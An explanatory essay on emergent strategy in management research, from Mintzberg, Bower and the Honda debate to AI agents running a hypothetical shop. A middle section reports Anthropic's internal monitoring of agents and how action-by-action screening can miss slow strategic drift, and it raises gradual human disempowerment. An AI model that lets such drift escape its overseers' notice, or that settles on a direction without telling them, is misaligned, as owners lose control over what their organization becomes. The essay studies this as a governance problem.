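# Emergent strategy: whether delegating operations to AI also delegates strategy

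## Strategy, operations and the question of delegation to AI

An organization's strategy is the course it follows to pursue its goals, including what it sells and to whom, how it competes, and where its money and people go. In most accounts of management, leaders choose the strategy and everyone else carries it out. Since the 1970s, researchers who study firms have challenged this division, finding that the strategy visible in a firm's conduct often grew out of many small operating and spending decisions and sometimes had little to do with the plan. Their work now also applies to companies that hand many of those small decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems while people still set the goals.

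Suppose the owner of a small shop has signed a lease and gives an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as placing orders and answering emails) a budget of $20,000 and one instruction, to make a profit. The agent has to decide nearly everything else. It chooses what to stock and whether to aim at office workers who want lunch or tourists who want presents. It sets prices and opening hours, picks suppliers, hires either a student for the weekends or an experienced shopkeeper, and decides how to handle a customer who wants a refund on an opened box. AI companies have already tried real shops of roughly this kind.

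The instruction to make a profit settles very little of this. Suppose the shop could earn $2,000 a month before rent and wages by selling either 4,000 snacks at a margin of 50 cents each or 100 gifts at a margin of $20. An owner who asked only for a profit could not complain about either, yet the two shops would have different customers, staff and reputations, and after a year converting one into the other would be expensive.

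The owner may have chosen the shop's strategy, having set the goal and the budget and kept the power to dismiss the agent at any time. The agent may have chosen it, since it made every choice that separates the snack shop from the gift shop. It is also possible that nobody did. Suppose the agent starts with phone accessories on 10% of the shelves, sees them sell, and gives them another 1% of the shelves each week. After a year they fill 62% of the shelves, though neither the agent nor the owner ever decided to run a phone-accessory shop. Management scholars call a pattern like this, which nobody intended beforehand, an emergent strategy.

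### Goals, strategies and operations

Managers usually arrange such choices on a ladder, with the broadest at the top.

| Rung | What it settles | In the shop | Who usually handles it in a large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the organization is for | Make a profit | The board and top managers |
| Strategy | The course of action: products, customers, way of competing | Sell gifts to tourists at high margins | Top managers |
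| Policy | A standing rule for cases that recur | Refund any unopened item within 30 days | Top and middle managers |
| Operation | One routine choice | Order 40 mugs on Tuesday | The front line |

On the ladder, a stated goal is what the people formally in charge say the organization is for. An operational decision is a routine choice that someone makes in running the organization, such as a price, an order or a ranking. Each rung limits the choices on the rung below without settling them, which is why "make a profit" fits both the snacks and the gifts.

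Whether a decision counts as a goal or a strategy also depends on one's position in the organization. When the headquarters of a retail chain decides to enter the gift trade, that is a strategy for headquarters but a goal for the Lisbon branch, whose manager then has to work out a strategy for meeting it.

In the shop, one owner and one agent make the decisions at every level. A large firm divides them among several groups of people. Front-line employees sell, buy, write code and answer customers. Middle managers run departments and product lines, turn targets into assignments, and decide which ideas from below to pass upward. Top managers, meaning the chief executive and a handful of colleagues, divide money among the parts of the firm. The board of directors, above them, appoints the chief executive and approves the largest commitments, but it meets only occasionally and sees almost none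 of the firm's daily choices.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its top-level governance in unusual detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public. The filing states the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law requires Anthropic to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the general authority to elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. These arrangements determine who leads the company and what they must aim for, but a three-way balance is an even less specific goal than "make a profit". Managers cannot use it to work out how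 much computing power to give to safety research this week, nor can engineers use it to decide what to build next.

The view that strategy comes down this ladder took its classic form in the 1960s and early 1970s. The business historian Alfred Chandler studied how Du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears had reorganized. In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), he separated the long-term decisions of executives at headquarters from the daily decisions of the people below, and argued that a firm's structure follows its strategy. Igor Ansoff, in *Corporate Strategy* (1965), turned the choice of products and markets into a planning procedure and treated operating decisions as a separate class. Kenneth Andrews of Harvard Business School divided the subject into formulation, which was the chief executive's job, and implementation. On this view, the owner is responsible for the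 shop's strategy, and if the owner never formulated one, the shop has none.

### The weak and the strong form of the thesis

The idea that operations are connected to strategy has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, operations influence strategy, because what an organization ends up doing depends in part on the small choices of whoever runs it. Hardly anyone disputes this now. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a chapter of a management textbook, treats it as normal in a large company, where headquarters issues mission statements, performance targets and capital budgets, and unit managers have considerable freedom to adapt and experiment within them. For the shop owner, the weak form implies only that it is worth looking at the shelves from time to time.

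The strong form holds that whoever runs operations makes the strategy, whatever goals the people in charge state. If this is right, the owner who said "make a profit" and handed over the rest has handed over the strategy too, and would also have done so by saying "serve the neighbourhood". The strong form is the one to test, because the weak form is generally accepted and implies very little about what an organization gives up when it delegates.

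A bit of notation makes the difference exact. Let S be the realized strategy, that is, the consistent pattern in what the organization actually did. It depends on the stated goal G, on the operator O who makes the daily choices, and on the circumstances E, such as customers and rivals:

S = f(G, O, E)

The weak form requires only that, for some goals and circumstances, changing O changes S. The strong form adds that once O and E are fixed, changing G makes no important difference to S. In principle, one could test these claims with a few shops on similar streets, first giving different agents the same instruction to see whether the shops diverge, then giving copies of one agent different instructions to see whether the shops still end up alike. If all the shops drift toward the same goods regardless of agent or instruction, the strong form fails too, because the market has determined the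 strategy.

The serious version of the strong form concerns the kind of goals leaders usually state, which are broad enough that many different strategies could satisfy them. Taken literally, the strong form is surely false, because an agent told to give its stock away would behave differently from one told to make a profit.

The strong form is also trivially true if "operations" includes every choice the owner does not make. The choice between snacks and gifts is strategic on any ranking of decisions, so an owner who hands it over has delegated strategy directly. The claim is interesting only if "operations" means decisions that are each too small to look like strategy. Defending it then requires showing that such decisions add up to a strategy, and that the people above cannot steer the total without making the decisions themselves.

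The failure of a firm's plans does not by itself show that its leaders have lost control of strategy. According to the Oregon State University chapter, opportunism by chief executives is probably the most important single reason firms depart from their intended strategies. When that is the cause, top management still decides the strategy, even though it has abandoned the plan.

### How much work AI does inside an AI company

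Chandler could assume that people carried out operations. At Anthropic that assumption no longer holds for much of the work. The company has reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the 90% in its headline the day after the October filing. A week later Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quoted the September share from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), along with its statement that the average daily amount of code per engineer from July to September was over 45 times the 2024 average.

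This is weaker evidence on the present question than it looks. It shows who writes the code, but people at a company can still decide what the code is for even when AI writes nearly all of it.

Anthropic's estimate for research and development is more relevant. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company posted in September 2026, sets out to measure how much of the work of building AI is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, published by KSL, that as of August Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March. Claude collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

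"Leads" here means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls this level "AI-led". It belongs to a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. To rate its own work, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The shop owner's arrangement with the agent roughly fits the description of AI-led work, so on this estimate about a quarter of the research work at one of the leading AI companies is already organized like the shop.

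People review little of what agents do at this scale. KSL reported that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic system screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews finished work. According to 凤凰网, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer.

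These systems look for dangerous actions, and the figures may be reassuring for that purpose. The figures are much less relevant to the drift in the shop. Each order that gives phone accessories another 1% of the shelves is harmless, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time for danger would approve all 52.

People don't have time to remedy this by reading everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read all of their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents, so more and more of what they know about the work comes from summaries.

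Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from around the world in which people used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change or which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude about 80% of the execution decisions. Taken at face value, these results fit the traditional hierarchy of strategy over operations, with people choosing the ends and the machine choosing the means.

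How far that counts against the strong form depends on the level of decision one considers. The study describes single sessions, typically of about four exchanges, so its planning decisions are mostly matters such as what to build this afternoon, which are already operational for the firm that employs the user. Claude made about 30% of these decisions. The study also left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use and where one would expect Claude to decide most.

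In research, small choices of this kind might add up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) described an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article points out that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such steps. A laboratory that lets Claude choose each one may, after some months, have a research direction without easily being able to establish who chose it.

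Anthropic stated in its amended filing, Europa Press reported, that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It also said it is considering changes to its safety policy so that humans remain in command of development. If only the weak form of the thesis is true, people can stay in command by setting the goals and checking the rest with reasonable care. If the strong form is true, setting the goals gives them much less control than it seems to. The same worry appears in the literature on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions by small steps. The company also warned investors, in terms that would apply equally to the shop owner, that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it may recognize a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

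## Deliberate and emergent strategy

If "strategy" means a plan made in advance, the phone-accessory shop has none, and it makes no sense to ask where its strategy came from. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, avoided this problem in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) by defining strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". By this definition, a car maker that brings out one small, cheap model after another has a strategy of selling small, cheap cars, even if its managers describe a different one in the annual report.

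With this definition, a researcher can compare what leaders meant to do with what happened. Suppose the shop owner had planned to sell gifts to tourists and close on Sundays. A year later the shop closes on Sundays, but it sells hardly any gifts, and phone accessories fill most of the shelves. The owner's original plan is the intended strategy. Closing on Sundays is a deliberate strategy, meaning a realized strategy that someone intended beforehand. Selling gifts is an unrealized strategy, and selling phone accessories is an emergent one.

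### Volkswagenwerk and Vietnam

Much like historians, Mintzberg and his colleagues listed each organization's decisions and events in order over several decades, looked for periods when the decisions were consistent, and then studied the moments when the pattern changed. The 1978 paper reports two of these studies, on the German car maker Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and on the United States government in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973.

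Volkswagenwerk kept to its intended strategy after the conditions that suited it had changed. Ferdinand Porsche designed the Beetle in the 1930s as a people's car for the Nazi government. Heinz Nordhoff, who took over the company in 1948, built its strategy around the Beetle, with one cheap, sturdy model, good servicing and heavy exports. He plainly intended this strategy, although he inherited the car and the factory. It worked very well through the 1950s. In the 1960s, as competition grew, Volkswagenwerk added models and bought the maker of Audi cars, but it still depended on the Beetle. It moved to a new range of water-cooled, front-wheel-drive cars, including the Golf of 1974, only in the early 1970s, after Nordhoff's death and two changes of chief executive.

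In Vietnam the realized strategy diverged from the intended one much sooner. President Kennedy intended in 1961 to advise the South Vietnamese army. Over three years the number of American advisers rose from under a thousand to about 16,000, and many of them took part in the fighting, although no president had announced a war. In 1965 President Johnson openly chose to escalate and sent bombers and ground troops. A pattern that had formed largely in small steps became the starting point for a deliberate strategy. The case also shows that emergent strategies are not always clever, though later management writing often treats them that way.

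Mintzberg concluded from the two histories that strategy forms in an interplay between a changing environment and bureaucratic momentum, with leaders mediating between them. Two cases can prove that patterns form without plans, but not how often this happens. *Tracking Strategies* later collected the whole series of studies, covering six businesses, two government bodies, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors, most of them over three or four decades. This sample is varied, but it is small and Mintzberg did not draw it at random.

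The book defines strategy as a pattern in actions, while the 1978 paper defined it as a pattern in decisions. The book's later wording works better for AI agents, because anyone can count the orders in an agent's log, but it can be hard to establish whether any person or program decided on their overall direction.

### Eight types between plan and accident

Few real strategies are wholly deliberate or wholly emergent. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated the two as ends of a continuum and set out the conditions a strategy would have to meet to be at either end.

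A perfectly deliberate strategy has to meet three conditions. Leaders must have had precise, detailed intentions before anyone acted. Virtually everyone in the organization must have shared or at least accepted those intentions. And outside events, such as a new rival or a change in the law, must not have interfered, so the environment must have been predictable, harmless or under the organization's control. A perfectly emergent strategy requires consistent action over time with no intention behind the consistency. Mintzberg and Waters thought this was about as rare as a perfectly deliberate strategy, because it is difficult to imagine people acting consistently without someone somewhere in the organization intending it.

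They placed eight types they had found in their research between these ends. The table lists them from most deliberate to most emergent and adds a version of each for the shop.

| Type | Where the pattern comes from | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A formal plan, with budgets and controls | The owner writes down goods, prices and hours and checks them every week |
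| Entrepreneurial | One leader's personal vision, which that leader can revise | The owner runs the counter and keeps the idea of the shop in mind |
| Ideological | Beliefs that the members hold in common | Everyone who works there believes in selling only local goods |
| Umbrella | Limits or broad targets from the leaders, within which others choose | The owner forbids anything under $15 and leaves the rest to the agent |
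| Process | Leaders' control over who decides and how | The owner picks the agent, its budget and its reporting rules, and leaves the goods to it |
| Unconnected | One part of the organization going its own way | The weekend student turns a corner into a second-hand bookstall |
| Consensus | People adjusting to each other until they converge | Student and agent each reorder what sold on the other's shift, and the shop fills up with stationery |
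| Imposed | Outside forces that leave little choice | The landlord bans food, which rules out snacks |

A strategy can be deliberate for one person and emergent for another. At the bookstall, the student intended the strategy but the owner did not. The same could happen if an AI agent settled on a line of goods in its planning notes and never told the owner. A de facto strategy is a realized strategy that governs an organization although nobody with formal authority chose it. It is emergent in the strict sense only if nobody at all intended it.

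### Leaving strategy open on purpose

The umbrella and process types are closest to what an owner does when handing a shop to an agent. In both, leaders know they cannot or should not make the detailed choices, and they arrange for a strategy to form without them. Mintzberg and Waters therefore called these strategies deliberately emergent.

Under an umbrella strategy, leaders control some of the content. They might require every product to belong to the expensive end of the market, for instance, without specifying any product. If the owner forbids goods under $15, the shop will not depend on cheap snacks. But headphones and chargers often cost more than $15, so phone accessories could still slowly take up more of the shelves, because the rule applies to single items and does not limit the mix. A rule that no product line may take more than 30% of the shelves would limit it. Accessories that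 started at 10% and gained one percentage point a week would reach that limit after 20 weeks.

Eventually someone acts outside the umbrella. Mintzberg and Waters gave leaders three options when this happens: stop the behaviour, leave it alone and see what comes of it, or move the umbrella to cover it. All three depend on the leader noticing. A manager with ten subordinates probably will, but the owner of an agent that places hundreds of orders a week may not, and the agent is then free to act outside the umbrella.

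In a process strategy, leaders control how strategy is made but leave its content to others. They choose whom to hire and promote, how to divide the organization, and how much money each part receives. A conglomerate's headquarters does this when it appoints division heads and lets each devise a strategy. With AI, the equivalent choices are the model, its standing instructions and tools, its budget, and the rules on when it must ask a person. The shop owner who stated only the goal "make a profit" made at least some of these choices, so on this classification the owner helped shape the strategy.

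How much leaders shape strategy by choosing who makes the decisions depends on how well they can predict what that decision-maker will do. A chief executive who has worked with a division head for fifteen years can predict quite a lot. Someone who picked an AI agent from a price list last month has little to go on, and may learn how it runs a shop only after it has started running one.

### Honda in America

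The best-known test of these ideas concerns motorcycles. In the 1970s the British government asked the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, why the British motorcycle industry was collapsing. Between 1968 and 1974, the British share of the American market for medium and large machines had fallen from 11% to 1%, while Honda alone had reached 43%. BCG's 1975 report explained Honda's success by production volume. Large sales of small motorcycles in Japan had lowered the cost of each machine, which allowed lower prices and brought still larger sales. With this cost advantage, the Japanese makers entered the American market with small machines and moved into larger ones segment by segment. Mair (1999) points out in *Learning from Japan?* that BCG had no data on Honda's costs and inferred them from falling prices.

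Readers took this to mean that Honda had followed a plan. Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed the executives who had opened Honda's American business and published a very different account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran the subsidiary from 1959, told him that they had had no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in the United States. Kawashima had suggested a target of 10% of American motorcycle imports. Takeo Fujisawa, the founder Soichiro Honda's partner and the company's chief strategist, authorized $1 million without examining the target.

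Honda's team arrived in Los Angeles with 300 motorcycles, divided equally among four models, and expected the larger ones to sell. By the spring of 1960 the larger models were leaking oil and their clutches were failing on long American roads, and Kawashima had to recall them. That left the 50cc Super Cub, which neither head office nor the established motorcycle dealers had much faith in. The team took it to sporting goods shops, hardware shops and lawn-mower repairers. Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles in the United States in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965. The advertising slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" came only in 1963, when sales were already rising, and Kawashima had preferred a different campaign.

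Mintzberg saw this as the purest form of emergent strategy, because Honda had succeeded with the product its managers thought least likely to succeed, one that a proper planning process would have removed at the start. *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) brought the parties together in the *California Management Review*. Michael Goold, one of BCG's original team, answered that the British government had asked what British firms could do next, and that BCG had never analysed how Honda formed its strategy. He added that advice to experiment and learn was of no use to an industry on the edge of bankruptcy. Mintzberg replied that the industry had kept declining after the report, and that managers who wanted to learn from Honda should have found out how it made its decisions. Pascale argued for more flexible forms of organization.

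Richard Rumelt, who had written a teaching case based on the BCG report, thought that neither side had proved its point. BCG's data did not show that Honda had intended the result, and Pascale's interviews were, in Rumelt's words, "not sufficient to disprove the existence of a coherent logic" behind the expansion up to 1980. The entry might have been improvised and the later advance planned. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the debate, since the two camps were largely describing different years. BCG wrote mainly about the late 1960s and early 1970s and gave the 1959 entry only a few sentences. Much of the detail in the planned version came from a Harvard teaching case that expanded on the report.

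Other evidence makes the pure versions even harder to defend. Fujisawa had decided to build a huge factory at Suzuka, which opened in 1960 to make the Super Cub in volume. He hoped it would help make Honda an international company. Building the factory was a deliberate choice, even if selling its output through those shops in California was not. In *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, the economist John Kay (2004) wrote of the BCG and Pascale versions that "only the naive will believe either account", because luck and judgment cannot be separated even in hindsight.

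*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) adds to the account of the 1959 entry, using interviews with Takayuki Kobayashi, the last surviving member of the original team, and recorded interviews with Kawashima. In the spring of 1960, when the big machines were failing, the department store chain Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half of Honda's total US sales that year. Kawashima refused without asking Fujisawa. By 1964 he had also begun to demand cash from dealers before delivery, at the risk of losing them.

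Kawashima made these choices by following what he had watched Fujisawa do in Japan, rather than by obeying an order from Japan or pursuing sales. Fujisawa had dropped a large, profitable customer because it could dictate Honda's production plans, bypassed established dealers to sell through bicycle shops, and repeatedly insisted on payment in advance. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that such a strategy is neither deliberate nor emergent by Mintzberg's definitions, because Fujisawa did not intend choices he did not know about, yet Kawashima made them by asking, in effect, what Fujisawa would have wanted.

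The evidence is good for the refusal of Montgomery Ward, where both men recalled wanting to avoid large distributors, and thinner for the cash rule, which no interview explains. Kawashima's advertising and his use of sporting goods shops could equally have been opportunism, as the two researchers acknowledge. But the mechanism still matters for delegation. Fujisawa ran American Honda by something like a process strategy. He chose Kawashima, supplied the money and stayed out of the decisions. The business resembled the one he would have built because Kawashima had spent eight years in the company learning his habits. An AI agent with access to an owner's past decisions could work in a similar way, but an agent told only to make a profit has no precedent to follow, and its habits come from its training.

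### Muddling through, logical incrementalism and drift

Emergent strategy is easily confused with two other accounts of how organizations move by small steps, but they describe different things. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reflecting on the Strategy Process*, by Mintzberg and Joseph Lampel, cites the proponents of both accounts alongside Mintzberg's own work.

In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody could solve a complex problem the way textbooks of the time recommended, by ranking all relevant values, examining every possible policy and choosing the best. In practice, he wrote, administrators compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, settle values and means together, count a policy as good if the people involved can agree on it, and expect to return to the problem later. Lindblom was describing how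 people make individual decisions, whereas emergent strategy is about the pattern that many decisions form. An administrator can muddle through for years without any consistent pattern appearing, and an emergent strategy can begin with a sudden change, which muddling through avoids.

James Brian Quinn's "logical incrementalism", set out in *Strategies for Change* (1980), also proceeds by small steps, but top managers take them on purpose. Quinn found that executives of large companies often had a broad direction in mind but delayed announcing it while they tested ideas, gathered support and kept their options open. The formal plan came late and confirmed what they had already begun. An outsider might mistake the result for an emergent strategy, but it is closer to the umbrella type because top managers intended its general direction throughout.

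Drift is the hardest to separate from emergence, because in both cases things change without anyone choosing the outcome. The difference is that emergent changes are consistent. In the shop, accessories gained a percentage point of shelf space every week, which formed a pattern. Suppose instead that the agent had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to add or remove a point. After a year, the share of shelf space for phone accessories would typically have moved about seven points up or down, but this would have been drift rather than strategy, because in most weeks nobody could have guessed the next change from the earlier ones.

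### Reading patterns into the past

The coin-tossing shop also illustrates the most common objection to Mintzberg's definition, that one can find a pattern in anything after the fact. If the shop began the year with ten lines of goods, each on a tenth of the shelves, and their shares changed at random, the luckiest line would typically hold about a fifth of the shelves by the end. A business historian could easily describe that growth as a bold strategic move.

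Mintzberg's procedure gives some protection against mistaking chance for a pattern. The decisions are listed before anyone interprets them, and a pattern that persists over thirty or forty years is much less likely to be an accident than one year's winner. A stricter safeguard is to state the pattern partway through and check whether it predicts later decisions. In the original example, "the shop is moving into phone accessories" passes that test easily, since the odds of 52 gains in a row by coin toss are about one in 4.5 quadrillion, while the candle theory would fail within weeks.

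Hindsight can distort accounts of planned strategy as well as emergent strategy. People who look back on a success tend to remember having intended it, and the teaching case on Honda shows outsiders supplying intentions that nobody had recorded. Mair adds that strategy writers passed over Honda's several crises and picked whichever single explanation suited their theory. A careful study therefore needs documents from the time that record both intentions and actions.

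In 1990 Mintzberg published a long critique of what he called the design school, arguing that leaders cannot know enough in advance to formulate a strategy and then hand it down for others to implement. Igor Ansoff, whose planning procedure was one of Mintzberg's main targets, replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* the following year. He argued that a strategy visible only in retrospect gives managers no guidance on what to do next. He added that trial and error takes time, and that in a fast-changing market a firm that waits to learn from its mistakes may lose customers to a rival that planned ahead. His own earlier research on American acquisitions had found that firms that planned their purchases did better than firms that did not.

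Mintzberg replied with the case of Honda in "Learning 1, Planning 0". He granted that firms need both but held that learning has to come first, because Honda's planners could not have known that the small motorcycle was the one to plan for. The title overstates the case for learning, because it rests on a single example whose meaning the participants were still disputing five years later. Honda's Suzuka factory, which supplied the motorcycles, would also count as evidence for planning.

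Ansoff's point about time applies to some extent to human firms, where a trial may take a season, but less to a shop agent that can try ten prices in an afternoon. When trials are that quick, learning by doing will often beat planning, and owners will have good commercial reasons to let strategy emerge.

### The claim that only 10–30% of intended strategy is realized

Students often learn about emergent strategy alongside a figure for how much intended strategy is realized. An open management textbook from the City University of New York (CUNY) states that "Mintzberg suggests only 10%–30% of intended strategy is realized", and the online course publisher Lumen Learning has the same sentence. If this figure were true, it would strongly support the view that plans hardly matter.

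The textbook cites no study for the figure. Its references include several of Mintzberg's works and Robert Grant's 2002 textbook *Contemporary Strategy Analysis*, on which it relies for its account of how firms make strategy. Mintzberg's 1978 and 1985 papers classify strategies and do not measure what share of them leaders carry through. His 1994 book on strategic planning quotes very high failure rates for strategies. A failure rate of 70% to 90% would mean that 10% to 30% succeed, which may be how the textbook's range arose, though this is a guess.

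Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, traced such failure rates to their sources. The sources that Mintzberg quoted, including business press articles from the early 1980s, referred to "interviews", "studies" or "experience" without estimating the rates themselves. Many of the other high figures came from consulting firms, which have an interest in persuading clients that strategies usually fail. Cândido and Santos sent more than 45 emails in search of the original reports and obtained hardly any. The studies they could examine used different definitions of failure, covered different kinds of project, and gave failure rates from 7% to 90%. Cândido and Santos concluded that nobody can yet give a robust figure.

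Even a reliable failure rate would not support the textbook sentence. Cândido and Santos count a strategy as a failure if the firm carried it out in full but got poor results, even though that strategy was completely realized. The percentage of a strategy that is realized also depends on how it is measured. A shop owner might plan to sell gifts, close on Sundays, hire a student for weekends and refund unopened goods within 30 days. If the owner does everything except sell gifts, 75% of the plan is realized by count, but almost none of it by revenue.

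## How resource allocation forms strategy inside a firm

Mintzberg's histories show that a strategy can form without a plan, but they don't explain how thousands of people in a large firm come to act consistently without being told to. Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School had already studied this question in *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), which examined how one large, diversified company decided which plants to build and which equipment to buy.

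Bower spent two years in the company's offices and plants and found that by the time a project reached the board, people lower down had already settled nearly everything about it. Finance textbooks had treated such decisions as a calculation, in which staff estimate the return on each project and the board funds those that earn more than the money costs. The term "resource allocation process" now covers all the steps by which people at different levels of a firm define, back and approve proposals for money, people and capacity.

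### Three processes at three levels

*Resource Allocation Process* (Manukonda, 2013), a review of the research that followed Bower's book, describes Bower's model as three processes that run at the same time at different levels of the firm.

Bower called the first process "definition." A front-line manager notices a gap between what the business is supposed to do and what it can do, such as a plant that cannot fill its orders. The manager works out what to build, how large it should be, what it will cost and how much it will sell. Whoever does this work also decides which alternatives to leave out, and senior managers probably won't hear of them.

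A defined project then needs impetus, the backing that carries it to the people who control the money. Middle managers, typically division heads, supply it by putting their names to the project, so their reputations depend on the result. A division head whose last few projects met their forecasts will find it easier to get the next one approved, and one whose projects failed may not be asked for another. Middle managers therefore back a few proposals and let the rest lapse. Bower thought these managers especially important because they can talk to engineers about machines and to top managers about the company as a whole.

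Top managers know too little about any single plant to check its sales forecast, and they mostly approve what reaches them. They have more influence through the structural context, which is the set of measures, rewards, reporting lines and approval rules that shape which proposals people make and support. A division that headquarters judges on this year's profit will propose different projects from one it judges on growth. Chandler had argued that a firm's structure follows its strategy. Manukonda points out that Bower's model also implies the converse, because structure determines which commitments the firm makes, and those commitments add up to its realized strategy.

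### One proposal on its way up

Suppose the retail chain with the Lisbon branch has sixty shops in five regions and sells mainly gifts. All the figures here are invented. In summer the Lisbon branch runs out of cold drinks by noon. Its manager considers buying either chilled cabinets for drinks and sandwiches or a locked display for jewellery, each costing $30,000 and likely to bring in an extra $9,000 of profit a year. Headquarters pays branch managers a bonus on the number of sales, and sandwiches produce many more sales than jewellery does. So the manager writes a proposal for the cabinets and never proposes the jewellery display.

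The regional manager likes the idea and asks for cabinets in all twelve of the region's branches, at a cost of $360,000. To keep costs down, the request includes a five-year contract with a supplier that delivers fresh food every morning. The regional manager's last three projects all met their forecasts.

The capital committee at headquarters approves the request in ten minutes, because the return is 30% against a required minimum of 15% and the sponsor has a good record. The other four regions copy the request. After two years the chain has spent $1.8 million, and cabinets fill a quarter of the floor in every shop, which adds up to the space of fifteen shops. Branches open at seven, and staff need food hygiene certificates. The board would probably have argued for months over a proposal to turn fifteen gift shops into food shops.

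The chain has made a strategic choice, though none of its documents would show it. In *Strategy Is Destiny*, Robert Burgelman of Stanford's business school, who did most to extend Bower's model, calls an action merely tactical if it does little to limit what the company can do afterwards. By that criterion, a single set of cabinets in Lisbon is tactical, while the five-year contract and the sixty refitted shops are strategic, even though the committee approved them on their rate of return. The most consequential decision may have been the Lisbon manager's choice of which idea to write up, and headquarters had influenced that choice through a bonus scheme unrelated to food.

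### How the official strategy catches up

In Bower's model, the structural context favours proposals that resemble what the firm already does. Burgelman wanted to know how anything else ever gets through. In two articles of 1983, one of them a study of new ventures inside a large diversified firm, he added a fourth process, the determination of strategic context, in which people argue an initiative from outside the current strategy into the official one. (He called such initiatives autonomous, and the ones that fit the current strategy induced.)

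Middle managers do most of the arguing for a new initiative. According to Manukonda's review, top managers usually know that the current strategy has problems but are unsure how to change it. They can either turn the initiative down or revise the strategy afterwards to fit it. In the retail chain, the regional manager might present two years of sandwich sales to the board, and the next annual report would announce a strategy of "gifts and food for people on the move". Readers of the report would assume that the strategy came before the sandwich sales.

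Burgelman argues that top managers should amend the official strategy only once they are reasonably sure that the new business can survive. He therefore expects a good official strategy to lag behind events often, and does not consider this a failure of leadership. The argument is reasonable for small ventures, where waiting does little harm and a failed experiment disappears. It is weaker for the chain, because the shops will already have been refitted by the time the board has its evidence.

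Bower and Clark Gilbert collected three decades of this research in *From Resource Allocation to Strategy* (2005). Their revised model gives more weight to forces outside the firm, especially customers and investors. The influence of customers showed most clearly in studies of disk-drive makers. Bower and Gilbert presented the idea to managers in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, "How Managers' Everyday Decisions Create—or Destroy—Your Company's Strategy". One of its cases is Opel, General Motors' German subsidiary. After the Berlin Wall opened, Opel's head, Louis Hughes, committed the company to building cars with an East German factory at Eisenach before General Motors had settled its own plan for the region. Because Hughes had a great deal of formal authority, the case is better evidence that headquarters can lose the initiative to a subsidiary than to front-line employees.

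Top managers can also bypass the process, and Manukonda's review lists situations in which they probably should. One is closing a business, since few managers will propose abolishing their own jobs. Another is making a commitment too large for any one division's budget or appetite for risk. But top managers lack the detailed knowledge of the people below them, and those who have to carry out the decision may not be committed to it.

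### BellSouth and U S WEST

If allocation forms strategy, two firms that start in similar positions could end up with very different strategies that neither planned. The 1984 break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, came close to testing this. It created seven regional telephone companies, each with a local monopoly, managers trained in the old Bell System, and the right to offer cellular service in its territory.

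Tomo Noda and Bower compared two of the regional Bell telephone companies, BellSouth and U S WEST, in "Strategy Making as Iterated Processes of Resource Allocation" (1996). BellSouth made mobile telephony one of its main businesses, buying cellular operations outside its home region and abroad. U S WEST committed far less, and in 1994 it agreed to combine its cellular business with AirTouch's.

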